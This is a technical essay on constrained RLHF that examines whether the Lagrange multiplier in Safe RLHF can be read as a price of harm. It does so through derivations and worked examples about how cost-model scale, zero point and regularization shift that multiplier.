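# How cost model scale and exploitation distort the learned price of harm in constrained RLHF

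## How constrained training puts a price on harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Helpfulness and safety often conflict in this training, because a full and well-organised answer to a dangerous question is helpful to the person who asked it. Constrained RLHF handles this conflict by learning separate scores for helpfulness and harm, and training the language model to maximise the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score under a limit.

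A number called the Lagrange multiplier, written λ, enforces the limit. It weights the harm score against the helpfulness score, and training adjusts it until the model complies. Economists commonly interpret such multipliers as prices. Under this interpretation, λ is the implicit harm price, meaning the reward given up per unit of harm avoided. If λ settles at 0.6, for example, avoiding one unit of harm would mean giving up 0.6 units of helpfulness. A developer could compare this price between models or argue that it is too low. Whether the interpretation is valid depends on where the two scores come from.

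### From human comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces RLHF to a convergence of several fields, including economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes the three usual stages. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on examples of good responses. They then train a reward model on human comparisons of responses, and finally use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards responses with high reward.

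A reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Given a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it returns a score $R(y,x)$. Nobody tells it what the score should be. The training data say only that a person, shown two responses to the same prompt, picked one of them. The bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how likely each choice is:

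$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(y_1,x) - R(y_2,x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(R(y_w,x)-R(y_l,x))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost.

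In the last stage the language model appears as a policy $\pi$, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as the new model concentrates on responses that the starting model would rarely have produced. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the penalty preserves the quality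 of the language and guards against overoptimization, where training keeps improving a learned score after the thing it stands for has stopped improving.

Lowering the coefficient β makes optimization much stronger. The policy that maximizes $J$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(y,x)/\beta}$. When one response scores one point above another, the ratio of their probabilities is 2.7 times what it was under the reference policy at β = 1, and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. With a small β, even small differences in score therefore largely determine which responses the policy gives.

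### Safe RLHF

Suppose someone asks a model how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal consequences, while another gives a structured, thorough answer. An annotator who has to pick the better response must decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and different annotators will decide differently. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to motivate asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately.

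Their annotators first labeled each response safe or unsafe. A response was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and child abuse. The annotators then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, judging each independently. In the example, B ranks higher on helpfulness, A ranks higher on harmlessness, and only A is labeled safe. Separating the criteria made annotators somewhat more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

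The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model $C(y,x)$, which also uses the Bradley-Terry formula but gives the more harmful response the higher score. Its training also uses the safe/unsafe labels, which push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below zero.

With both models in hand, the natural demand would be that no response ever scores above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible response to every prompt, so Dai and colleagues settled for an average:

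$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] \le b.$$

Here $b$ is the budget, the highest average harm score the trained model may have. Individual responses can still exceed it if others score low enough to offset them. Dai and colleagues set the budget at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two. Slides for the paper's conference presentation, *Safe RLHF* (2024), describe the parameter that sets the budget as a way to overshoot the constraint, because a stricter average leaves fewer responses with scores above zero.

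The constraint now has to become something that a training step can act on. The Lagrangian method folds it into the objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Training updates the policy to increase $L$ and λ to decrease it. If the average cost is over budget, the bracket is positive and λ rises, lowering $L$, until the policy can gain more by cutting cost than by adding reward. If the average cost is under budget, λ falls, which reduces the penalty on cost. For any fixed λ, optimizing the policy is ordinary RLHF with the combined score $R - \lambda C$ in place of $R$.

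Training alternates between updating the language model on the combined score and adjusting λ. The algorithm raises λ when a moving average of recent cost scores is above the budget and lowers it when the average is below. Dai and colleagues compared this method with fixing the weight in advance, at seven values between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those from the adjusted λ.

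Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that could produce both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. They trained it in three rounds, each with newly collected comparisons and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that succeeded. Human annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. Human judges also found Beaver-v3 more helpful by 364 Elo points, a gap at which judges should prefer the stronger model's response about 89% of the time.

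These results are from 2023, on a model that is tiny by present standards. They still matter here because people, not the cost model, labeled the harm, and by their labels constrained training did reduce it. We can conclude little from this about what the final λ meant, because a weight can steer training well without being interpretable.

Researchers have since extended and modified the method. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Safe RLHF-V* to models that take images as well as text, and Du and colleagues reduced the number of models to train from three to two. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaced the adjusted multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the threshold. In 2026 Chittepu and colleagues applied the same trade-off to models whose weights stay frozen. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the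 2023 formulation as standard and takes its scores from the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released.

### Why the multiplier is a price

Let $V(b)$ be the highest value of $J$ that any policy can reach under budget $b$. A larger budget allows every policy that a smaller one does, so $V$ never falls as $b$ rises. The claim is that λ, at the optimum, equals the slope of $V$, which is the gain in $V$ per unit of extra budget.

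Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, prove this for problems that minimize a quantity. With the signs turned round for maximization, the argument takes three lines. Write $\lambda^*$ for the optimal multiplier at budget $b$, and $c(\pi)$ for the average cost of a policy. Suppose that the largest value of the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, over all policies, is exactly $V(b)$. (Optimizers call this strong duality, and it needs conditions that come up below.) No policy can beat that maximum, so for every policy

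$$J(\pi) - \lambda^*\big(c(\pi) - b\big) \le V(b).$$

Now change the budget to $b'$ and consider any policy that meets it, so that $c(\pi) \le b'$. Because $\lambda^*$ is not negative,

$$J(\pi) \le V(b) + \lambda^*\big(c(\pi)-b\big) \le V(b) + \lambda^*(b'-b).$$

This holds for every policy that meets the new budget, including the best one, and therefore

$$V(b') \le V(b) + \lambda^*(b'-b).$$

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope $\lambda^*$ that touches $V$ at $b$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. If $V$ is smooth at $b$, the two slopes must agree there, so $V'(b) = \lambda^*$. The inequality also implies that loosening the budget by a whole unit gains at most $\lambda^*$, and tightening it by a unit loses at least $\lambda^*$.

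Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* illustrate it with a factory short of raw material, where the multiplier is the most the firm would pay for one more unit. An economics tutorial, *Optimization with an equality constraint*, gives an example closer to constrained RLHF. A law restricts how a firm may combine its inputs, and an inspector offers to overlook a small violation of size ε. The largest bribe worth paying is about ελ, where λ is the multiplier. In constrained training, the violation corresponds to extra average cost, and the largest bribe corresponds to the resulting gain in the objective.

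A made-up numerical example has one prompt and two possible responses. A detailed answer has reward 3 and cost 2, and a refusal has reward 1 and cost −2. The starting model gives each half the time. If the trained model gives the detailed answer with probability $p$, its average reward is $1 + 2p$ and its average cost is $-2 + 4p$. Each extra unit of budget allows $p$ to rise by 0.25, which raises the average reward by 0.5. Without a KL penalty, λ is therefore 0.5. The combined score $R - 0.5\,C$ is 2 for both responses, so training at this λ does not favor either.

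| Budget $b$ | Share of detailed answers | Average reward | λ without KL penalty | λ with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The phrase "reward given up per unit of harm avoided" leaves out the KL penalty, whose effect appears in the last column. $V$ is the best value of reward minus this penalty. At a budget of 1, the model has moved away from its starting point to answer more often, and loosening the budget would move it further, so a larger penalty would offset part of the gain in reward. At a budget of −1, loosening moves the model back towards its starting point, which lowers the penalty as well as raising the reward. The policy and the two scores at each budget are the same in both columns, yet λ differs. So even in the ideal case, the multiplier measures reward net of the KL penalty, and it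 equals the reward given up only where the penalty is negligible at the margin.

A real multiplier can act as a price in much this way, on the scales of the learned reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues, who call $\lambda^*$ a "shadow price for harmfulness", estimated it at 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B using a small set of prompts. They then drew several responses to each test prompt and kept the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. Multipliers below 0.6 put the average cost over budget, while larger ones kept it under budget but lost helpfulness unnecessarily.

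### What the derivation assumes

The price is above zero only if the budget binds, meaning it stops the model from doing something it would otherwise do. In the example, a budget of 3 rules out nothing, because even a model that always gives the detailed answer has an average cost of 2. An extra unit of budget is then worthless, so λ = 0. The general rule, called complementary slackness, is that at the optimum either the average cost equals the budget or the multiplier is zero. In symbols, $\lambda^*\,(c(\pi^*) - b) = 0$.

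A multiplier can be zero because the model was already safe, because the budget is lax, or because the cost model gives low scores to harmful responses. A zero therefore does not show that harm is unimportant or that preventing it would not reduce reward. A small multiplier is ambiguous in the same way.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached the optimum. Chittepu and colleagues point out that, over all possible policies, the objective is concave and average cost is a weighted sum of the policy's probabilities. Concavity means that any local maximum is also a global one. Strong duality then follows if at least one policy has an average cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). A model that refuses everything would often meet this condition, provided that the cost model scores refusals low enough.

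In practice, training adjusts the weights of one neural network rather than searching over all possible policies. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that the problem is no longer concave in those weights, so practical methods use alternating, approximate updates. Dai and colleagues started λ at 1, 0.5 and 1 in their three rounds and trained for three or four passes over the data. The final λ in such a run is the last value the update rule produced before training stopped. It may be close to the slope of $V$, but the derivation does not guarantee this.

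The budget is measured in points on the cost model's scale, and λ is the exchange rate between reward points and cost points. Dai and colleagues set the budget at −3 in both the second and third rounds, but each round used a separately trained cost model, so the shared number does not by itself make the two limits equally strict.

The derivation does not depend on $C$ measuring harm. If $C$ were the number of words in a response, every line would still hold, and λ would be the price of a word. λ is a price of harm only to the extent that the cost score tracks true harm, meaning the harm that careful human judgment or a better measure would find. Two results give reason to check how closely it does. On held-out comparisons, the cost models of Dai and colleagues ranked the more harmful response higher only about three times in four. And when Chittepu and colleagues varied λ in their Llama experiment,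 the released Beaver cost model's scores showed large changes in harmfulness, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same responses showed almost none. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness largely moved together (a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the Beaver models). That explanation is plausible, but some of the change in cost may still not have been a change in harm.

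Anyone who quotes λ as the price of harm assumes two things about the cost score. The first is that a unit of cost represents the same amount of true harm across prompts, cost models and training runs. The second is that lower cost means less true harm, including for the responses that training finds by pushing the score down.

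## What human comparisons fix in a harm score, and what they leave open

Training a cost model means looking for scores that make annotators' picks probable. If every possible pick is as probable under one set of scores as under another, further comparisons cannot distinguish the two sets. Comparisons determine the scale of a learned score but leave its offset arbitrary, though practitioners sometimes call both arbitrary. The scale reflects how reliably annotators agree rather than how bad the harm is.

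### Why comparisons give no zero point

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators judge $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(C(y_1,x) - C(y_2,x))$. Now add to every score an amount $k(x)$, which may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for all responses to one prompt:

$$[C(y_1,x) + k(x)] - [C(y_2,x) + k(x)] = C(y_1,x) - C(y_2,x).$$

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the difference between any two scores unchanged, so every probability and the fit to the whole dataset stay the same. Multiplying the scores by a factor also multiplies the differences, so the factor does not cancel.

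| Change to the scores | Response A | Response B | Chance that annotators judge B more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 1 | 88% |
| Add 5 | 4 | 6 | 88% |
| Halve | −0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Double | −2 | 2 | 98% |

Adding the same constant to the value of every alternative doesn't change which one the decision maker picks. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program that fits choice models, calls this a location shift.

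The number of such free constants depends on which items have been compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other, a single convention, such as making all scores sum to zero, is enough to fix the scores. A chess league usually meets that condition, but preference data for language models do not, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt and formed every pair among them, which leaves one free constant for each prompt.

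A prompt about baking bread might have three harmless answers, and a prompt about poison three dangerous ones. Human comparisons rank the answers to each prompt by harm, but they don't show whether the most harmful bread answer is more harmful than the least harmful poison answer. A budget of 0 on the average score would therefore have no definite meaning.

A trained network still outputs definite numbers. Their level comes from the network's starting weights, the use of the same weights for all prompts, and regularization (here, a penalty on large scores). If the network could score each prompt independently, a penalty on squared scores would favor adding whichever constant centers that prompt's scores on zero, so the bread answers and the poison answers would have the same average score.

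### What one point of the score measures

Suppose 73 of 100 annotators judge B more harmful than A. The score gap that best fits this is $\log(73/27)$, about one point. A gap of two points would predict 88 picks for B and fit worse. For a single pair, the best-fitting gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of annotators who pick B, so the choices determine a scale.

Discrete-choice econometrics, the study of how people choose among alternatives such as a car or a bus, has a standard account of what this scale represents. Applied to harm, it assumes that an annotator perceives the true harm $H$ of a response plus an error, which varies from one judgment to the next. If the errors follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution) with a spread proportional to $1/a$, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model, and

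$$C(y_1,x) - C(y_2,x) = a\,\big[H(y_1,x) - H(y_2,x)\big].$$

The number $a$ measures how consistently annotators choose. In *Note on the scale parameter*, Bierlaire describes the two extremes: at $a = 0$ the choices are coin flips, and as $a$ grows without limit people always pick the alternative with the higher value. The comparisons identify only the product of $a$ and the difference in $H$, not how that product divides into consistency and harm. Analysts usually set $a$ to 1 for convenience, but Bierlaire warns that this does not make the parameter go away. Doubling the scores with $a$ fixed worsens the fit, but econometricians can still call the scale unidentified because doubling the scores and halving $a$ leaves the fit unchanged.

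A minor harm can therefore get a larger fitted gap than a grave one. If two answers differ only in a mild swear word, and 95% of annotators notice it and mark that answer as more harmful, the fitted gap is 2.9 points. If one of two answers to a medical question contains a dosage error that could kill, but the error is hard to spot and only 60% of annotators mark that answer as more harmful, the gap is 0.4 points. The cost scale then weights the swear word about seven times as heavily as the potentially fatal error. A grave difference that annotators see clearly but dispute because their values differ would also get a small gap.

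Consistency also varies between people. Fiebig and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, describe an argument that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is purely a scale effect, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others. Two groups can share the same preferences and differ only in the size of their errors, and Davis, Burton and Kragt list several models that allow for this. They also cite other researchers' warning that even a model with separate terms for scale and preference may fail to tell the two apart.

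Safe RLHF reports 66.53% agreement on safety among its annotators. If every pair were equally hard, and this were the chance that two annotators make the same pick, each annotator would side with the majority about 79% of the time, which corresponds to a cost gap of 1.3 points. Clearer instructions that raised agreement to 80% would widen the gap to 2.1 points. λ would also change, even though the responses and the harm in them would be the same, because λ is measured in reward points per cost point.

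Agreement may still track harm reasonably well, because graver differences are usually easier to see. A reanalysis in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) partly supports this. It used an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true differences were known. Across all participants, the log-odds of a correct choice rose by 1.14 for each step of true difference. In a uniform task like this one, agreement therefore carries information about the size of a difference.

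The individual participants varied much more. Their slopes ran from 0.45 to 2.70, so the least sensitive person would judge a one-step difference correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Judging angles is very different from judging harm, so this sixfold spread doesn't estimate how much safety annotators differ. But I see no reason to expect less variation among annotators who have to weigh hate speech, financial crime and self-harm in the same dataset.

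Xing models the problem by multiplying each true difference by annotators' attention to that comparison. The proportions between scores survive only if attention is the same everywhere, because every score is then off by the same factor. Annotators may split evenly because two responses are equally harmful, or because one is much worse in a way that most of them miss, and the recorded choices look the same in both cases. In the experiment with the bars, a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The time people took to answer carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, so response times recorded by annotation platforms may contain information that the choices lack.

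Uneven attention can even reverse the order of the scores. Suppose A, B and C have true harms of 2, 1 and 0. Asked which is more harmful, 60% of annotators pick A over B, 60% pick A over C, and 88% pick B over C, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority is correct each time, but no set of scores can reproduce all three percentages. The A–B and B–C results correspond to gaps of 0.4 and 2.0, which add up to a gap of 2.4 between A and C, but the A–C result corresponds to a gap of only 0.4. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which makes B the most harmful.

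Real data look milder than Xing's constructed example. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two chatbots, 15,001 votes on 32 models were inconsistent with any single set of scores at the 1% significance level. The inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins. A single set of scores seems to describe most of what people chose there. The votes don't show whether the gaps between scores are proportional to anything beyond how much people agree.

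### Scores that grow without limit

If all annotators pick B, no finite gap fits best. The loss on that pair, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for a gap of $\Delta$, keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.127 at two points, 0.018 at four and 0.0003 at eight. Fang and colleagues give the general condition, which goes back to a 1957 result by Ford. Finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however one divides the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten some item in the other. If one item wins every comparison, this condition fails and the item's score goes to infinity.

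A pair with only one recorded choice can't show any disagreement. If a cost model can rank every training pair correctly, it can always improve its fit by multiplying all its scores by a larger number, which it can do by scaling up the weights of its last layer. The scale of the scores then depends on when training stops. Dai and colleagues trained their cost models for two passes over the data in each round, and a third pass could have increased the scale further without any new judgments about harm.

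Regularization also stops the gap from growing. Dai and colleagues added a penalty $\rho\,\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)^2]$ to the cost model's loss to stabilize training and help the model generalize, with ρ set to 0 in the first round and 0.01 in the next two. For one unanimous pair with no safety labels, the best gap Δ is where the gain from widening it equals the extra penalty, or $\sigma(-\Delta) = \rho\Delta/2$. This gap is 5.8 points at ρ = 0.001, 3.9 at ρ = 0.01 and 2.1 at ρ = 0.1, and it has no limit at ρ = 0. So a setting chosen to stabilize training can change the size of a point by a factor of two or three.

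The first-round cost model therefore had no explicit restraint on its scores, but the later two did. It is hard to judge how much this changed their units in practice, because the prompts, responses and comparisons also changed between rounds.

### A zero point from safety labels

Safe RLHF gets its zero point from the safe/unsafe labels. Write $s = +1$ for a response that annotators labeled unsafe and $s = -1$ for one they labeled safe. In the harm data the "winner" $y_w$ of a comparison is the more harmful response. Leaving out the penalty, the loss is

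$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_w,x) - C(y_l,x))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w\,C(y_w,x)) + \log\sigma(s_l\,C(y_l,x))\big].$$

The first expectation is the ordinary comparison loss. Dai and colleagues interpret the second as a comparison too, against an imaginary response $y_0$ that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and scores zero. An unsafe label counts as a judgment that the response is more harmful than $y_0$, and this judgment has probability $\sigma(C(y,x) - 0)$. A safe label counts as the opposite judgment, with probability $\sigma(-C(y,x))$.

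Adding a constant to every score now changes the loss, because it moves the real responses relative to the imaginary borderline response, which always scores zero. Each prompt has its own borderline response, so the labels also rule out adding a different constant for each prompt. If the labels were the only data, a score of 0 would mean that half of annotators would call the response unsafe, and a score of 1 would mean that 73% would.

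The zero point worked reasonably well on held-out data. The sign of the score matched the human label 95.62% of the time in the first round and about 85% of the time in the next two. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds split Alpaca-7B's responses almost evenly around zero, which is consistent with annotators labeling 53.08% of them harmful.

Constrained training needs the zero point set by the safety labels, because without it there is no meaningful way to determine whether the model is over budget. Dai and colleagues note that removing the labels and no longer updating λ turns the method back into training with a fixed weight. When they relied on labels alone, using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less, as judged by GPT-4. The comparisons seem to add useful information about which of two unsafe responses is worse, or which of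 two safe ones is safer.

The labels do not add a unit of harm. The comparison with $y_0$ uses the same logistic formula as every other comparison, so distance from zero again reflects how consistently people would give the label. An insult and instructions for a terrorist attack both count as unsafe under the 14 categories. If every annotator labels both unsafe, the label terms push both scores upward in the same way, and only regularization and the end of training limit how far they rise.

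In Safe RLHF, the first round's budget of 0 therefore stays the same limit if all the costs are multiplied by a common factor, but the later rounds' budget of −3 becomes stricter or laxer depending on how widely the cost model spreads its scores. Giving −3 a fixed meaning would require outside information, such as the rate of harmful responses at that score.

### Can comparisons push a safe response above zero?

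*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that even the zero point is unreliable. When annotators compare two harmless responses, they must mark one as more harmful, and the comparison loss raises its score. According to the paper, enough comparisons will outweigh the safe label, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of responses.

An appendix works this out with three responses. The response $y_1$ is very safe, $y_2$ is safe but slightly less so, and $y_3$ is unsafe with a score far above zero. The calculation holds $C_1$ at −0.9 and assumes $N$ comparisons that all find $y_2$ more harmful than $y_1$, together with $K$ label terms for $y_2$. The part of the loss that involves $C_2$ is then

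$$-N\log\sigma(C_2 - C_1) - K\log\sigma(-C_2),$$

and it is smallest where the upward push of the comparisons equals the downward push of the labels:

$$N\,\big[1 - \sigma(C_2 - C_1)\big] = K\,\sigma(C_2).$$

$K = 5$ responses give $N = K(K-1)/2 = 10$ pairs, so $N/K = 2$, and the solution is a cost of about +0.1 for a response that annotators labeled safe. More responses would raise both the ratio and the cost.

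The arithmetic is correct, but the positive cost appears only because the example holds $C_1$, the score of $y_1$, fixed. In real training, the cost model sets both scores. Lowering both by one point, from −0.9 and +0.1 to −1.9 and −0.9, keeps the gap between them the same, so the comparison term does not change. Both safe labels now fit better, so the loss falls. Each further step down lowers it again, so without regularization there is no finite optimum and both scores decrease towards minus infinity.

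The example also has too few label terms. Safe RLHF's loss includes a label term for each response in every comparison, so ten comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$ would add ten label terms for $y_2$, not the five in the example. With $N = K$ and $C_1$ still at −0.9, the condition above becomes $1 - \sigma(C_2 - C_1) = \sigma(C_2)$. This holds when $C_2 - C_1 = -C_2$, or $C_2 = C_1/2 = -0.45$. The less safe response then scores halfway between the very safe one and the imaginary borderline response, which is sensible. Comparisons with $y_3$, which the example leaves out, would add more safe labels for $y_2$ and lower its score further.

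With the right count and both scores free, no amount of regularization makes $C_2$ positive again. If $C_2$ were zero or higher, its label would push it down with a strength of at least one half, and the comparison could offset this push only if $C_1$ were at least as high as $C_2$. But then the comparison and the label would both push $C_1$ down, and the penalty would push it down or have no effect, so this cannot be an optimum. At ρ = 0.01, $C_1$ settles at about −5.4 and $C_2$ at about −2.5.

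Another calculation in the paper, meant to show that the loss over-penalizes safe responses, reverses the roles of the two responses. It scores a safe response −0.916 and an unsafe one 2.609, which is the right order, but gets a large loss because it enters the safe response as the winner of the comparison. In Safe RLHF's harm data, the winner is the more harmful response. With the roles corrected, the comparison loss is only 0.03, and the total with both label terms is 0.44.

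A weaker form of the objection holds when annotators disagree about the labels. Suppose 45% of annotators would label each of two responses unsafe, but 90% agree that the second is more harmful. Training on the labels alone would give both a cost slightly below zero. The combined loss gives them costs of about −0.80 and +0.36, so the second response gets a positive cost even though most annotators consider it safe. Once the loss includes comparisons, a cost of zero no longer exactly marks the point where half of annotators would call a response unsafe.

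Safe responses sometimes score above zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives the example of a novelist who asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response says that it takes a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. It is labeled safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model gives it a cost of 0.80. The paper attributes such scores partly to the model's sensitivity to alarming words, which would be a learned error and could occur wherever the zero point was set.

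## How a change of units changes the multiplier

A longer training run or a weaker penalty on large scores can spread a cost model's scores further apart, and if the model is trained only on comparisons, the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. Stretching or shifting the scores doesn't change how harmful the responses are, but it can change λ and sometimes the trained language model, depending on whether the developer adjusts the budget to match.

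### Stretching the scores

Cost enters the Lagrangian only through the term $\lambda\,(c(\pi) - b)$, where $c(\pi)$ is a policy's average cost and $b$ is the budget. Suppose a developer multiplies every cost and the budget by a positive number $a$. Dividing λ by $a$ restores the original term:

$$\frac{\lambda}{a}\,\big(a\,c(\pi) - a\,b\big) = \lambda\,\big(c(\pi) - b\big).$$

Multiplying the cost and the budget by $a > 0$ doesn't change which policies meet the budget or which of them is best, but it changes the optimal multiplier from $\lambda^*$ to $\lambda^*/a$. A scale with ten times as many points gives a multiplier one tenth as large for an identical model.

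Stretching the reward has the opposite effect. If the developer multiplies both the reward and the KL coefficient β by $m$, the objective $J$ becomes $mJ$, the best policy stays the same, and λ grows by the factor $m$. β has to change as well because it sets how many reward points a unit of KL divergence costs. With β left alone, doubling the reward gives

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = 2\Big(\mathbb{E}[R] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big),$$

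which affects the policy in the same way as halving β. Keeping β fixed while retraining the reward model can therefore strengthen or weaken optimization by accident.

Any limit on λ also depends on these units. Du and colleagues cap λ at 10 in the version of their method that adjusts it during training. If their cost model's scores and the budget were one tenth as large, a run that had needed a λ of 2 would need 20, which exceeds the cap.

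### Moving the zero point

Adding a constant to every cost does nothing to the policy as long as λ stays fixed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, and Chittepu and colleagues both derive the best policy for a given λ:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{(R(y,x) - \lambda C(y,x))/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)}.$$

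Here $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. If every cost rises by $k$, the numerator for every response and $Z_\lambda(x)$ are both multiplied by $e^{-\lambda k/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. This holds even if $k$ differs from prompt to prompt.

Constrained training, however, adjusts λ by comparing the average cost with the budget, and the average has risen by $k$. Requiring $c(\pi) + k \le b$ is the same as requiring $c(\pi) \le b - k$, so training settles on the policy and multiplier that the stricter budget $b - k$ would have produced with the original costs.

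How far λ moves depends on how much the policy can still lower its cost. Chittepu and colleagues show that a small increase in λ lowers the average cost at a rate of $\mathrm{Var}(C)/\beta$, where $\mathrm{Var}(C)$ is the variance of cost among the policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. To compensate for a small offset $k$, λ must therefore rise by about $k\beta/\mathrm{Var}(C)$. When a policy's responses to each prompt all have nearly the same cost, the variance is close to zero and even a small offset raises λ sharply.

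### An example with two answers

Take one prompt with two answers that the starting model gives equally often. The full answer has reward 2 and cost +1, and the cautious answer has reward 0 and cost −1. Let β = 1 and let $p$ be the trained model's share of full answers. When the budget binds, the average cost equals the budget, which determines $p$:

$$p\,C_{\text{full}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{cautious}} = b.$$

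The formula for the best policy then determines λ. The starting probabilities are equal and $Z_\lambda$ cancels when one answer's probability is divided by the other's, so

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\Delta R - \lambda\,\Delta C}{\beta}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda = \frac{\Delta R - \beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}}{\Delta C},$$

where $\Delta R$ and $\Delta C$ are the full answer's reward and cost minus those of the cautious answer. At a budget of 0 the first equation is $2p - 1 = 0$, so $p = 0.5$. The logarithm is then zero, and λ = 2/2 = 1.

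| Cost scores | Cost of full / cautious answer | Budget | Share of full answers | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 / −1 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Tripled | +3 / −3 | 0 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Raised by 0.5 | +1.5 / −0.5 | 0 | 25% | 1.55 |
| Original | +1 / −1 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.45 |
| Tripled | +3 / −3 | 1.5 | 75% | 0.15 |
| Tripled | +3 / −3 | 0.5 | 58% | 0.28 |

Tripling the costs at a budget of 0 divides λ by three and changes nothing else, because tripling the budget leaves it at 0. Adding 0.5 to each cost halves the share of full answers and increases λ by more than half, although both answers are as harmful as before.

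The last row shows that λ can fall even when the limit on harm becomes stricter. With the original scores and a budget of 0.5, λ is 0.45. If retraining the cost model triples its scores and the developer keeps the same budget, λ falls to 0.28. The limit is now stricter, because a budget of 0.5 on the new scale is only 0.17 on the old one. Multiplying the new λ by 3 to convert it to the old units gives about 0.83, nearly twice the original value.

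Doubling both the reward and β in the fourth row would double λ to 0.90. Doubling the reward alone would raise it to 1.45. The share of full answers would stay at 75% in both cases, because the budget alone determines that share when the model has only two possible answers. With more possible answers, doubling the reward alone would usually change the policy too.

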